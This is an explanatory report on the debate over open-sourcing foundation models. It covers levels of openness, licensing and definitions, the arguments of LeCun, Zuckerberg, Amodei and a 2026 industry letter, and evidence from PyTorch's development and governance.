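# The case for open-sourcing foundation models: open research, shared platforms and the speed of AI progress

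## What can be made open, and what does each kind of openness allow?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, as well as many that anyone can download for free. Developers have never agreed on how much of a foundation model to publish. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 with its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A year later it held back GPT-2, citing worries about spam and offensive output, and released it nine months after that, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the analyst firm RedMonk.

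People who favour openness argue that it speeds up research, that it makes AI safer, and that restrictions mostly hinder defenders. In these claims, "open" can refer to a published paper, a shared software library, downloadable model weights, or the full recipe for training a model. Evidence about one of these often has little bearing on another. For instance, the success of a software library does not show that publishing weights is safe.

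### The parts of a model

Every foundation model starts from an architecture, the plan of the calculation that turns an input into an output. The plan includes billions of numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training and then saved in a file. For a language model, software first cuts the training text into short pieces called tokens. The training code then has the model repeatedly predict the next token, and after each batch of predictions it adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely.

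*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built a model with 32 billion weights. Ai2 trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on a smaller selection heavy in code and mathematics, then on long documents. Post-training then turned this text predictor into a usable assistant. This stage used example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn a reward. All this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the training process.

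Running a model's weights requires suitable chips and inference code, the program that performs the calculation. Most people use a model only through a service that somebody else operates. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists an interface, standing instructions to the model, content filters and logs of what users do as parts that the service adds. Outsiders can use a closed model only through such a service, and the text they receive may come from one language model or several.

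### What an outsider can do with each

Open research means publishing methods, results and research code. Readers of a paper can learn the idea, criticise it and try it on their own models. With the code, they can also rerun the experiment if they have the hardware. Neither the paper nor the code gives them the finished model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the architecture, the size and the mix of training text, but OpenAI did not release the weights. A rival that wanted a similar model had to write the code, gather the text and pay for the training.

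A shared platform is common software or hosting on which many groups build. Examples are PyTorch, a library for writing and training neural networks, and the Hugging Face hub, a website where people post models and datasets. Anyone can read PyTorch's code, propose a fix and use the library in a commercial product. Basdevant and colleagues place such frameworks in the infrastructure underneath the model. Open infrastructure does not make the model built on it open. PyTorch contains no trained foundation model, and a company can use it to build an entirely closed one.

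An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to get the model's probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities matter to researchers, who often get only the final text from a closed service.

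The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has described what changes when a model's weights are made public. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at far less cost than building one. They can also compress it, merge it with another model, or run it on their own machines, so a hospital could use it without sending its records elsewhere. The developer can no longer see what users do. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and downloaded weights do not include the filters and logs of a hosted service.

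A user who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. The full version needs 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the most compressed version needs at least four, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Users without that hardware have to rent it or go to a hosting company, so they still rely on a service, but they can choose the provider.

Outsiders can't learn how a model was trained from its weights alone. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from research on reinforcement learning, where researchers had been testing new training methods on open-weight models with undisclosed data. If that data already included the test questions, scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the method, and rewards that have nothing to do with correctness can appear to work as well as rewards for correct answers. Outsiders may suspect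 this but can't check without access to the data.

An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Ai2's Olmo 3 is almost fully open. Ai2 released the datasets, the code for each stage of development, the training logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. An outsider can search the data for a test question or, with enough computing power, resume training from a checkpoint with a different recipe. In November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five small models that share an architecture and a recipe, so that researchers can study how abilities develop with size and training.

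Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is a good comparison because it is the same size as the larger Olmo 3 model and Alibaba has not disclosed its training data.

| | GPT-3, from the 2020 paper alone | Qwen 3 32B: open weights, undisclosed data | Olmo 3 32B: fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The method and results | The method in part, plus the architecture | The method, code, data and logs |
| Reproduce | Only with new code, similar data and a large budget | No, since the data are missing | Closely, for roughly $2.75 million in computing |
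| Run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect | No | The released weights | Weights from every stage, and the data behind them |
| Fine-tune | No | Yes, from the finished model | Yes, from any stage |

Full openness does not seem to reduce performance much at this size. In Ai2's own tests, the updated Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics competition, 78.1 to 70.9, and lost on a coding benchmark, 83.3 to 90.2.

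### Why nobody can take weights back

Once weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them. Hugging Face can delete a page, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep their copies and can share them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it.

Nobody can recall an old version of PyTorch either, but software differs from models in how a repair works and who wants it. A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, so a maintainer rewrites those lines and publishes a new version, which users install because the bug puts them at risk. A fault in a model isn't confined to lines that someone can rewrite. If a model has learned from data it should never have seen, Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove the information without retraining, although they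 mention projects that try to make weights patchable like code.

If the developer retrains the model and publishes better weights, ordinary users may well switch. But if the old version helped people do harm, the users who matter most have a reason to keep it. A company that hosts a closed model can change the weights or filters on its own servers, and every user gets the change with the next request. Users find ways around the safeguards on closed models too, but the company can respond when they do.

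Licences give developers only weak control over how others use their open-weight models. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that its models were used in Chinese military work. The legal basis for such licences is also uncertain. A lawyer at the Linux Foundation, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, argues that a file of weights is just data and contains nothing that copyright protects.

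A release can be irreversible without being dangerous, which is why much of the debate is about marginal risk. This is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. NTIA also excludes what people can already do with openly released weights, so a model that would have added a lot of risk one year may add very little the next.

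### The quarrel over "open source"

In software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI). In late 2024 OSI published a definition for AI, under which anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must include where to get any data that is public or for sale, but it need not include all the data itself.

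Many well-known "open" models still don't meet the definition. When volunteers tested models against it, Ai2's earlier OLMo and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

Some critics think the definition is still far too lax. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called it "terrible". He argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the network gets programmed, so a definition that lets it stay secret makes no sense. The Free Software Foundation is milder. According to FOSS Force (2025), it would call a model nonfree if the medical records used to train it were withheld, but might excuse people for using the model to diagnose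 disease.

OSI replies that data differs from source code. People who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and the volunteers who worked on the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for making modifications. Privacy and copyright law often forbid sharing data. OSI argues that if every dataset had to be public, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche and include almost no medical AI.

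How much needs to be open depends largely on what people want to do with a model. Weights and some code are largely enough for changing how it behaves, and many hobbyists want little more. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who use open models, found that members know what is missing from most "open" releases but care mainly about the weights, because they could never afford to retrain a large model. Schneier has the stronger argument when the goal is to work out why a model behaves as it does, or to rebuild it. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement argues that weights are not enough even for modification, because many worthwhile changes have to be made early in training.

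Neither camp defends the common habit of calling a bare weights file "open source". Critics call it open washing. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels instead:

- "Open Source AI with Open Data" has everything public, including the full training data.
- "Open Source AI" may leave out data that the developer cannot legally or technically share, if the developer describes it in detail.
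- "Open Weights AI" has weights and the code to run them, under a standard open-source licence.
- "Weights Available AI" has the same parts under a licence that restricts use.

The labels are voluntary, but they make it easy to count the models at each level of openness. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* put half of the 40 models in its sample that were not closed in the third group, half in the fourth and none in the top two. Olmo and Pythia would have qualified for the top two, but RedMonk left them out as not competitive enough. So advocates who cite the record of open-source software in support of today's leading open models are comparing that software with models that nobody outside the developer can rebuild. Companies that release weights are not necessarily candid about the rest, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on disclosure,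 rates open-weight developers higher overall but describes some of the most prominent among them as "quite opaque".

### Who releases what in late 2026

With few exceptions, the largest and strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. They include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. Their licences differ, even within one company. RedMonk notes that Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence, but the 2.4-trillion-weight version under one that restricts commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is more restrictive than its licence for K2.

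Europe's main entry is Mistral Large 4. In the United States, Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and described it as "fully open-weights". Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reported that Ergo has Amazon's own licence and that users must follow an acceptable-use policy. Under the G7 labels, it therefore looks more like "Weights Available". Nvidia, by contrast, is moving Nemotron and several other model families to OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation (2026) wrote for AI models. Nvidia can be generous because it sells the chips people need to run the models.

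The companies with the most capable models keep them closed. Anthropic offers Claude only as a service. OpenAI and Google do the same with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, but both have also released smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma. Meta went from the open-weight Llama to a closed model called Muse Spark. By December, Amazon was listing a "Muse Spark Open" among Ergo's open-weight competitors.

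Fully open releases remain rare, but they are getting bigger. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM published K2 Horizon, a set of six models, with their training data, code and checkpoints (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). The largest has 375 billion weights, more than ten times as many as Olmo 3.

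## What exactly is the argument for openness, and who disputes it?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, testified at a US Senate intelligence committee hearing on AI and national security in September 2023. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that shared work on open models would make AI "progress faster, more reliably, and more securely". Advocates have since shifted their emphasis, but that statement already contains most of their case and most of the gaps that critics attack.

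### The argument in five steps

LeCun's written statement is short and runs its points together. In order, they are:

1. Many businesses and researchers would struggle to build an advanced model themselves. Sharing models gives them tools they would otherwise lack.
2. The more people can test a model, the more weaknesses they find, and an open community can then fix these in public view.
3. An open model can become an industry standard, as the internet did in the 1990s. Companies then build on it, and dozens of them no longer need to develop their own.
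4. AI therefore improves faster and becomes more reliable and more secure.
5. American developers will improve open models faster than rivals can pick them up, so the United States keeps its lead.

His evidence is the history of software. Linux and other open-source programs run the internet, and companies such as IBM were already helping their customers share code in the 1950s and 1960s. In his spoken remarks, published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he credited American leadership to the free exchange of "scientific papers, code, and trained models". Large language models that anyone could download had existed for only a few years, so his claim about trained models rested mostly on the decades-long record of sharing papers and code.

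LeCun also conceded to the senators that not every model can or should be open, and that proprietary models have a role. His opponents could agree with that, but he gave no rule for deciding which models to hold back, and people have been arguing about that rule ever since.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 3 has not gone as he expected. Three years later, companies are still training many separate models, open and closed, and none has become the standard. The software around the models has come much closer to being standardized, since Meta, Amazon and their Chinese competitors can all release weights that run on the same few open-source programs. As for step 5, the American lead now rests on closed models.

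The safety claim rests on the remaining step, step 2, which involves finding weaknesses and fixing them. Publishing weights clearly helps people find weaknesses, but fixing them is harder because nobody can recall the old copies.

### Is a model infrastructure?

Talk of "democratizing access" reminded Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, of the early social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later and, in his view, never did. LeCun answered that the AI systems released so far were basic infrastructure, not much use until somebody customised them. He said infrastructure tends to end up open because open platforms are safer and easier to adapt.

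Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified alongside him, accepted only part of this. Ding thought open source made sense for fundamental architecture, such as the protocols that govern internet addresses. He was less convinced that it was the best way to limit harm from specific, powerful models. For those he preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, which let outsiders use the model through a programming interface. Researchers could still experiment with it, while OpenAI could set rules and block people, as it did with developers in China.

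Ding's distinction has held up. A protocol is an agreement about how machines exchange data and cannot do tasks itself. The models of 2023 needed a lot of work before they could do a job, so LeCun's description was at least defensible then. It is a poor fit for a model like Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026 and advertises for long, complex software tasks. The more a model can do straight after download, the less the history of internet protocols helps predict the effects of releasing it.

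### The argument from sovereignty

By June 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs. That month he gave a keynote at a United Nations open-source event in New York, and the UN published an automatic transcript. He still compared AI to the internet, where open-source software on ordinary hardware had displaced the proprietary systems of companies such as Sun Microsystems, but he no longer appealed to American leadership. He now warned that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants made by a handful of companies on the US West Coast and in China. He said every AI system is biased in some way, so people need many different assistants for the same reason they need many different newspapers.

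Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone. LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train one model together. Each partner would train on its own data and computers, and share only parameter vectors, which are lists of the model's weights. Anyone could then fine-tune the result for a particular language or population. In June he cited a first workshop in Paris and partners from the EU, India, Japan and elsewhere. The finished model's weights would be open, but not all of its training data would be, because the design lets contributors keep their data private.

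LeCun's cultural diversity argument is different from the one he gave the Senate. Someone could believe that closed companies make faster progress, and are even safer, and still want open models for the sake of cultural diversity. Evidence about speed is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it. LeCun said that people will use the best system available, so an open model that lags far behind would do little for diversity.

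LeCun had also become blunter about risk. He called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons "very, very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to a 15th-century ban on the printing press. The comparison works best for a model that only passes on knowledge. But in the same speech he said language models can invent new things in two fields, mathematics and coding, and cyberattacks require coding.

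### What if someone wants the harm?

LeCun's 2023 testimony deals mostly with faults that everyone wants fixed, such as a hospital's model giving bad advice. Its argument is much weaker when users deliberately misuse a model.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took this up in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter of July 2024 that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. Like LeCun, he relied on public scrutiny to limit accidental harm. For deliberate harm, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. He added that developers need models no supplier can take away from them, and that rival states would probably steal closed weights anyway. Meta could share its models, he explained, because selling access to them was not its business.

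Two years later Zuckerberg extended the argument to AI far beyond human ability. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He likewise reasons that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, they would use it to secure their systems.

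A trial and an attack on a computer network are less alike than Zuckerberg suggests. The sides in a trial take turns before a judge, but a network attacker can choose when to strike and needs only one unpatched machine, so equally skilled attackers and defenders may not be evenly matched. Zuckerberg seems to see this, because he also expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems first.

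The essay also makes a weaker case for downloadable weights than its author intends. A free hosted service can put powerful AI in everyone's hands too, and Meta plans to offer one to billions of people. Downloadable weights add independence from the company that runs the service. That may well be worth having, but the lawyer example doesn't show why.

### What Meta has released since 2024

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg expected Llama to become the most advanced model family in the industry from 2025, but it fell behind. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, with closed weights in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the earlier strategy.

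Meta then partly reversed course. Alongside the August 2026 essay, it released Muse Glimmer, a small, permissively licensed model that runs on a personal computer, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Two months later, it released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion at a time, and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence has limited commercial terms. Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public.

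Three days before that release, Meta had launched a stronger family, Muse Wonder, which customers can use only through Meta's products and API. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it would ever open the models. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, told her the company was "still committed to open source".

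So Meta now opens good models and sells access to its best ones. This fits LeCun's concession that some models should stay closed, but it fits poorly with what Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 about Meta's business. The news agency AFP, in ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026), describes Meta as trying to earn money from something other than advertising and reserving new models for paying subscribers. Meta may be keeping Muse Wonder closed for safety, revenue or both, and its public statements don't make clear which.

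### The letter of July 2026

The argument had become urgent by the summer of 2026, as some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter to US policymakers, published by Nvidia as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that it was meant to head off limits imposed on open models in the name of safety. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later. Microsoft's posting of the same letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

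Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every small task. They say open weights also force developers, cloud companies and chip makers to compete harder, and let customers keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. This part of the case does require downloadable weights, since a customer who only rents a model can lose it whenever the owner changes its terms.

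The signatories argue that keeping a model closed is not enough to make it safe, because thieves can break in, users can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders never detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights, they say, let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, the people who protect computer systems need models of comparable ability.

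The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories conclude that a ban would be the wrong response. They may be right, but a ban is only the most extreme option. A developer could also delay a release, or give vetted defenders access before the public. Defenders need the capability, but that doesn't mean everyone must be able to download it.

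The letter also favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". In his essay, Zuckerberg similarly says of biology that the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. That policy is workable for a hosted service, but with open weights a change of strategy could affect only the next release.

### What Amodei accepts and what he rejects

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July. He agrees with parts of the letter. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says they widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also agrees that unlawful distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs without permission, calls for targeted measures. He denies that Anthropic has ever asked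 for a ban on open weights, and argues that banning their use by American businesses would be pointless as a safety measure because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well.

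The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that open models "broaden defensive capability". They never claimed that defenders must have the advantage in every field, so his biology example, if it is right, refutes a stronger claim than the one in the letter. But the claim that openness may make AI safer is only a reason to investigate whether it does, and gives no assurance about the next model that somebody releases.

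Amodei doesn't claim to know whether open models pose more risk. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says these should show whether they do. The two sides differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The signatories want governments to wait for evidence of harm before intervening, while Amodei wants developers to wait for test results before releasing a model. Whether it is worse to delay a release unnecessarily or to release too early depends on what the model can do. Delaying a better translation model unnecessarily deprives users of it and protects nobody, but releasing a model too early can't be undone if it can help design a pandemic virus.

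### Who stands to gain?

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two more of the first signatories, invest in start-ups that would rather not pay top prices for AI. On the other side, Anthropic sells access to closed models, a business that cheap open models threaten. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

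When the letter first appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Their signatures are weak testimony against their own interest, because the letter asks governments not to restrict open weights but does not commit any signatory to release a model.

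None of this shows that either side is wrong. Whether outside testers find more faults in an open model doesn't depend on who makes the claim. Positions don't always match financial interests either. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) has worked for years to destroy Meta's business model but still sided with Zuckerberg on open-source AI, because it fears a future in which a few oligarchs control everything. Amodei opposes a ban that, by his own account, would protect American AI companies from competition. A company's commercial interest is a better reason to check what evidence it leaves out than to reject its argument. A company that sells chips has little incentive to study how people misuse the models that run on them, and a company that sells closed models has little incentive to publicise what outsiders have achieved with open ones.

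### Three claims that evidence could count against

Advocates often state their claims so loosely that no result could contradict them. They need to specify which type of openness they mean and what they are comparing it with when they call it faster, safer or slower. Claims about what openness "usually" does are also more useful to test than claims about what it "necessarily" does, which a single counterexample can disprove.

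**The speed claim** is that AI abilities improve sooner when developers share their research, software or weights than when they keep them private. Counting papers or downloads can't establish this, because a lot of activity may produce little progress. The claim would be weakened if closed companies stopped publishing and progress continued at the same rate both inside and outside them. The claim about weights in particular would be weakened if researchers got equally good results from paid access to closed models, or if few improvements in the leading models could be traced to work on open ones. Openness might also slow progress by discouraging investment. If so, developers would cut spending on new models once rivals could copy them freely.

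The **safety** claim is that releasing a model's weights leads to less harm than offering the same model as a closed service that independent researchers can test. The comparison assumes outside testing because a closed model that no outsider may examine would be too weak an alternative. The claim would be weaker if testers with supervised access to closed models found faults as quickly as testers with the weights. It would be weaker still if users routinely stripped the safeguards from open models and nobody developed safeguards that resisted removal, or if good repairs existed but the people causing harm kept using the old version. Shared software has a different and simpler test, which is how long it takes after a flaw is discovered for most users to install the fix.

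The **defence** claim is that limiting the open release of a capability delays defenders more than attackers. Testing it requires the date when defenders can use the capability effectively and the date when attackers can. If attackers already have an equivalent model, the limit can't delay them and the claim is probably true. It would be false if vetted defenders got the capability promptly through a private programme while attackers had to wait. Cases where attackers used a newly released model before defenders could repair their systems would also count against it. Each field needs its own dates, because a software company can sometimes issue a repair within hours, while vaccinating a population takes much longer.

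## What has sharing PyTorch done for AI research, and is a common platform more secure?

Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, created the PyTorch library and released it to the public in 2017. Most AI researchers who publish code now write it in PyTorch, so it is probably the best example advocates have of a shared platform. Its development is also easy to trace, because a public log records each change to the code and its author.

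### What PyTorch does

Adjusting a model's weights during training requires calculating whether the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, and how steeply. These slopes are called gradients, and PyTorch's most important feature is that it calculates them automatically.

Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts y by multiplying x by w. Suppose w = 2, x = 3 and the correct answer is y = 5. The model predicts 6, which is 1 too high. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, (wx − y)², which here equals 1. PyTorch records each step as it does this calculation. It then goes back through the steps in reverse order and multiplies their slopes together, so the last column of this table runs from the bottom up:

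| Step | Result | Slope of this step | Product so far, going backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = w × x | 6 | 3 (a moves 3 times as much as w) | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |
| b = a − y | 1 | 1 (b moves as much as a) | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| error = b² | 1 | 2b = 2 (the error moves twice as much as b) | 2 |

The gradient is 6, which means that a small rise in w increases the error by about six times as much. To check, set w to 2.01. The error becomes 1.0609, a rise of about six times 0.01. Training should therefore lower w. If the software subtracts a hundredth of the gradient, w becomes 1.94 and the error falls to about 0.67. In PyTorch the whole calculation takes three lines, and a fourth displays the answer:

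```
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
error = (w * 3 - 5) ** 2
error.backward()
print(w.grad)    # tensor(6.)
```

Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, call this method reverse-mode automatic differentiation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight in the model. Changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the error would instead take a separate run for each weight, or 32 billion runs for a model the size of the larger Olmo 3.

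Without such tools, researchers had to derive the gradients on paper and write the code for the backward pass themselves. A new network design meant a new derivation, and a mistake in the algebra might make the model learn badly without crashing the program. They also needed code that ran the calculation efficiently on graphics chips.

Theano and TensorFlow took over this work before PyTorch did, but they made users describe the entire calculation in advance as a fixed graph, which the software then ran. That can improve speed, but it makes mistakes harder to trace. PyTorch runs each line immediately, so a researcher can stop halfway and print an intermediate result. Its designers were willing to give up about 10% of the speed to make it much simpler to use.

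### Where the savings come from

PyTorch comes with standard network layers, tools for loading data, and optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes in the weights. A researcher with an idea about one of these parts can replace it and keep the rest. Paszke and colleagues give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes and a second tries to spot them. Training them involves two measures of error that each depend on both models, which rigid tools handle badly. In PyTorch, the training step takes fewer than twenty lines of code. Other groups have since built on PyTorch, most visibly Hugging Face, whose Transformers library provides ready-made code for many well-known models.

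A common framework also helps people check each other's work. If a paper's code is in PyTorch, another group can run it, change one thing and compare the results. They don't have to translate it from an unfamiliar framework first, which could alter the outcome if the two frameworks have different default settings.

Sharing PyTorch may save the most work on hardware. Each family of chips needs its own low-level code, and without a common framework every laboratory would have to adapt its software to every chip it wanted to use. With a common framework, the chip's maker can write the code that connects the two once, and existing programs then run on the new chip with few changes. Yue and Nagle (2025) found in *Igniting Innovation* that almost all of Google's contributions to PyTorch went into making it run well on Google's own chips. Google competes with Meta for advertising and sponsors a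 rival framework, but it still wanted PyTorch users as cloud customers.

The automatic tests that check each change to PyTorch cost more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), with Meta and Amazon's cloud division paying the most. Universities and start-ups benefit from the tests without paying for them.

A student who learns PyTorch at university can use it in most laboratories and companies, so a new employee doesn't have to spend months learning a private system. All of this is good reason to expect faster research, but the time saved is hard to estimate.

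### From Torch to the PyTorch Foundation

*Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) traces modern deep learning frameworks back to Torch, an academic library from 2002. Caffe became a favourite for computer vision in 2014, and Google's TensorFlow overtook the other frameworks after its release in 2015. Like Torch, PyTorch ran code immediately, but it did so in Python, which many scientists already used. It caught on quickly, and 296 papers submitted to a single machine learning conference in 2019 mentioned it. TensorFlow's second version, released the same year, adopted immediate execution from PyTorch.

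By 2023, PyTorch appeared in about 80% of the papers that named a framework at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). Yue and Nagle put its share at almost 70% among machine learning papers with public code. Neither figure includes researchers who publish no code and name no framework, which is common at closed laboratories. PyTorch's lead came later outside research. TensorFlow was still slightly ahead in a 2023 survey of software developers, and PyTorch overtook it on Kaggle, a data science competition site, in late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025).

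In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta on its governing board. The foundation has since taken on related projects, including vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently, and DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many chips. PyTorch 2.15 came out in October 2026, according to the foundation's *Announcements*.

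The membership is now thoroughly international. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon joined at the highest level (Linux Foundation, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, 2026). American and Chinese companies that compete fiercely over models maintain these tools together. That is good for research in general, but it doesn't support LeCun's argument that openness would keep the United States ahead.

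### Did outsiders contribute more once Meta gave up control?

Meta's stated aim in handing over control of PyTorch in 2022 was to attract other companies' money and code and so "accelerate progress in AI research". PyTorch was open source throughout, so the handover changed who decided its future but not who could use it. Yue and Nagle tested whether it attracted code from other companies. They collected the public record of changes by 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, and worked out the contributors' employers from their email addresses and online profiles.

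They treated April to September 2022 as a separate transition period, because Meta was already discussing the plan privately with some companies. The table gives the share of each group's contributors who changed the code in an average month, calculated from the study's regression coefficients:

| Contributors | Before | Transition | After the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
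| All other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| of these, chip makers | 9.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| of these, the rest | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Participation by other companies rose by about a third. Yue and Nagle put the increase at about 25%, but they divide it by the later, higher level. When compared with contributors who had no known company, the increase after the handover could also be due to chance. Meta's staff contributed more during the transition and then less. Because Meta made most of the changes to PyTorch, this decline offset most of the gain from other companies, and total participation hardly rose.

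The result for chip makers is much firmer. Their participation doubled (the study reports 47%, again measured against the later level), while participation by app developers and cloud companies fell slightly. Yue and Nagle explain the difference by what each group has to lose. A company that builds an app with PyTorch can keep using the software whatever Meta decides. A chip maker has to write code that connects its chip to PyTorch's inner workings, and Meta could once have made that work worthless by dropping support for the chip. Economists call this risk a hold-up problem, and a board with many members makes it less likely. Nvidia was the exception and contributed less after the change. Its chips were already so popular that Meta could hardly have dropped them.

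ChatGPT appeared about two months after the announcement, so chip makers might have worked harder on PyTorch anyway as demand for AI grew rapidly. To test this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control. Chip makers' participation in TensorFlow fell about as fast as everyone else's, so a general boom doesn't explain their increased work on PyTorch. They could instead have moved their effort from TensorFlow to PyTorch because PyTorch was winning. Yue and Nagle doubt this, partly because very few individuals contributed to both. But a company can shift its effort by assigning different people.

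Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which took over PyTorch, but a net gain close to zero is hardly the result a sponsor would want. The handover was also incomplete. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could give final approval to a change, because Meta runs its own products on the newest version of the code.

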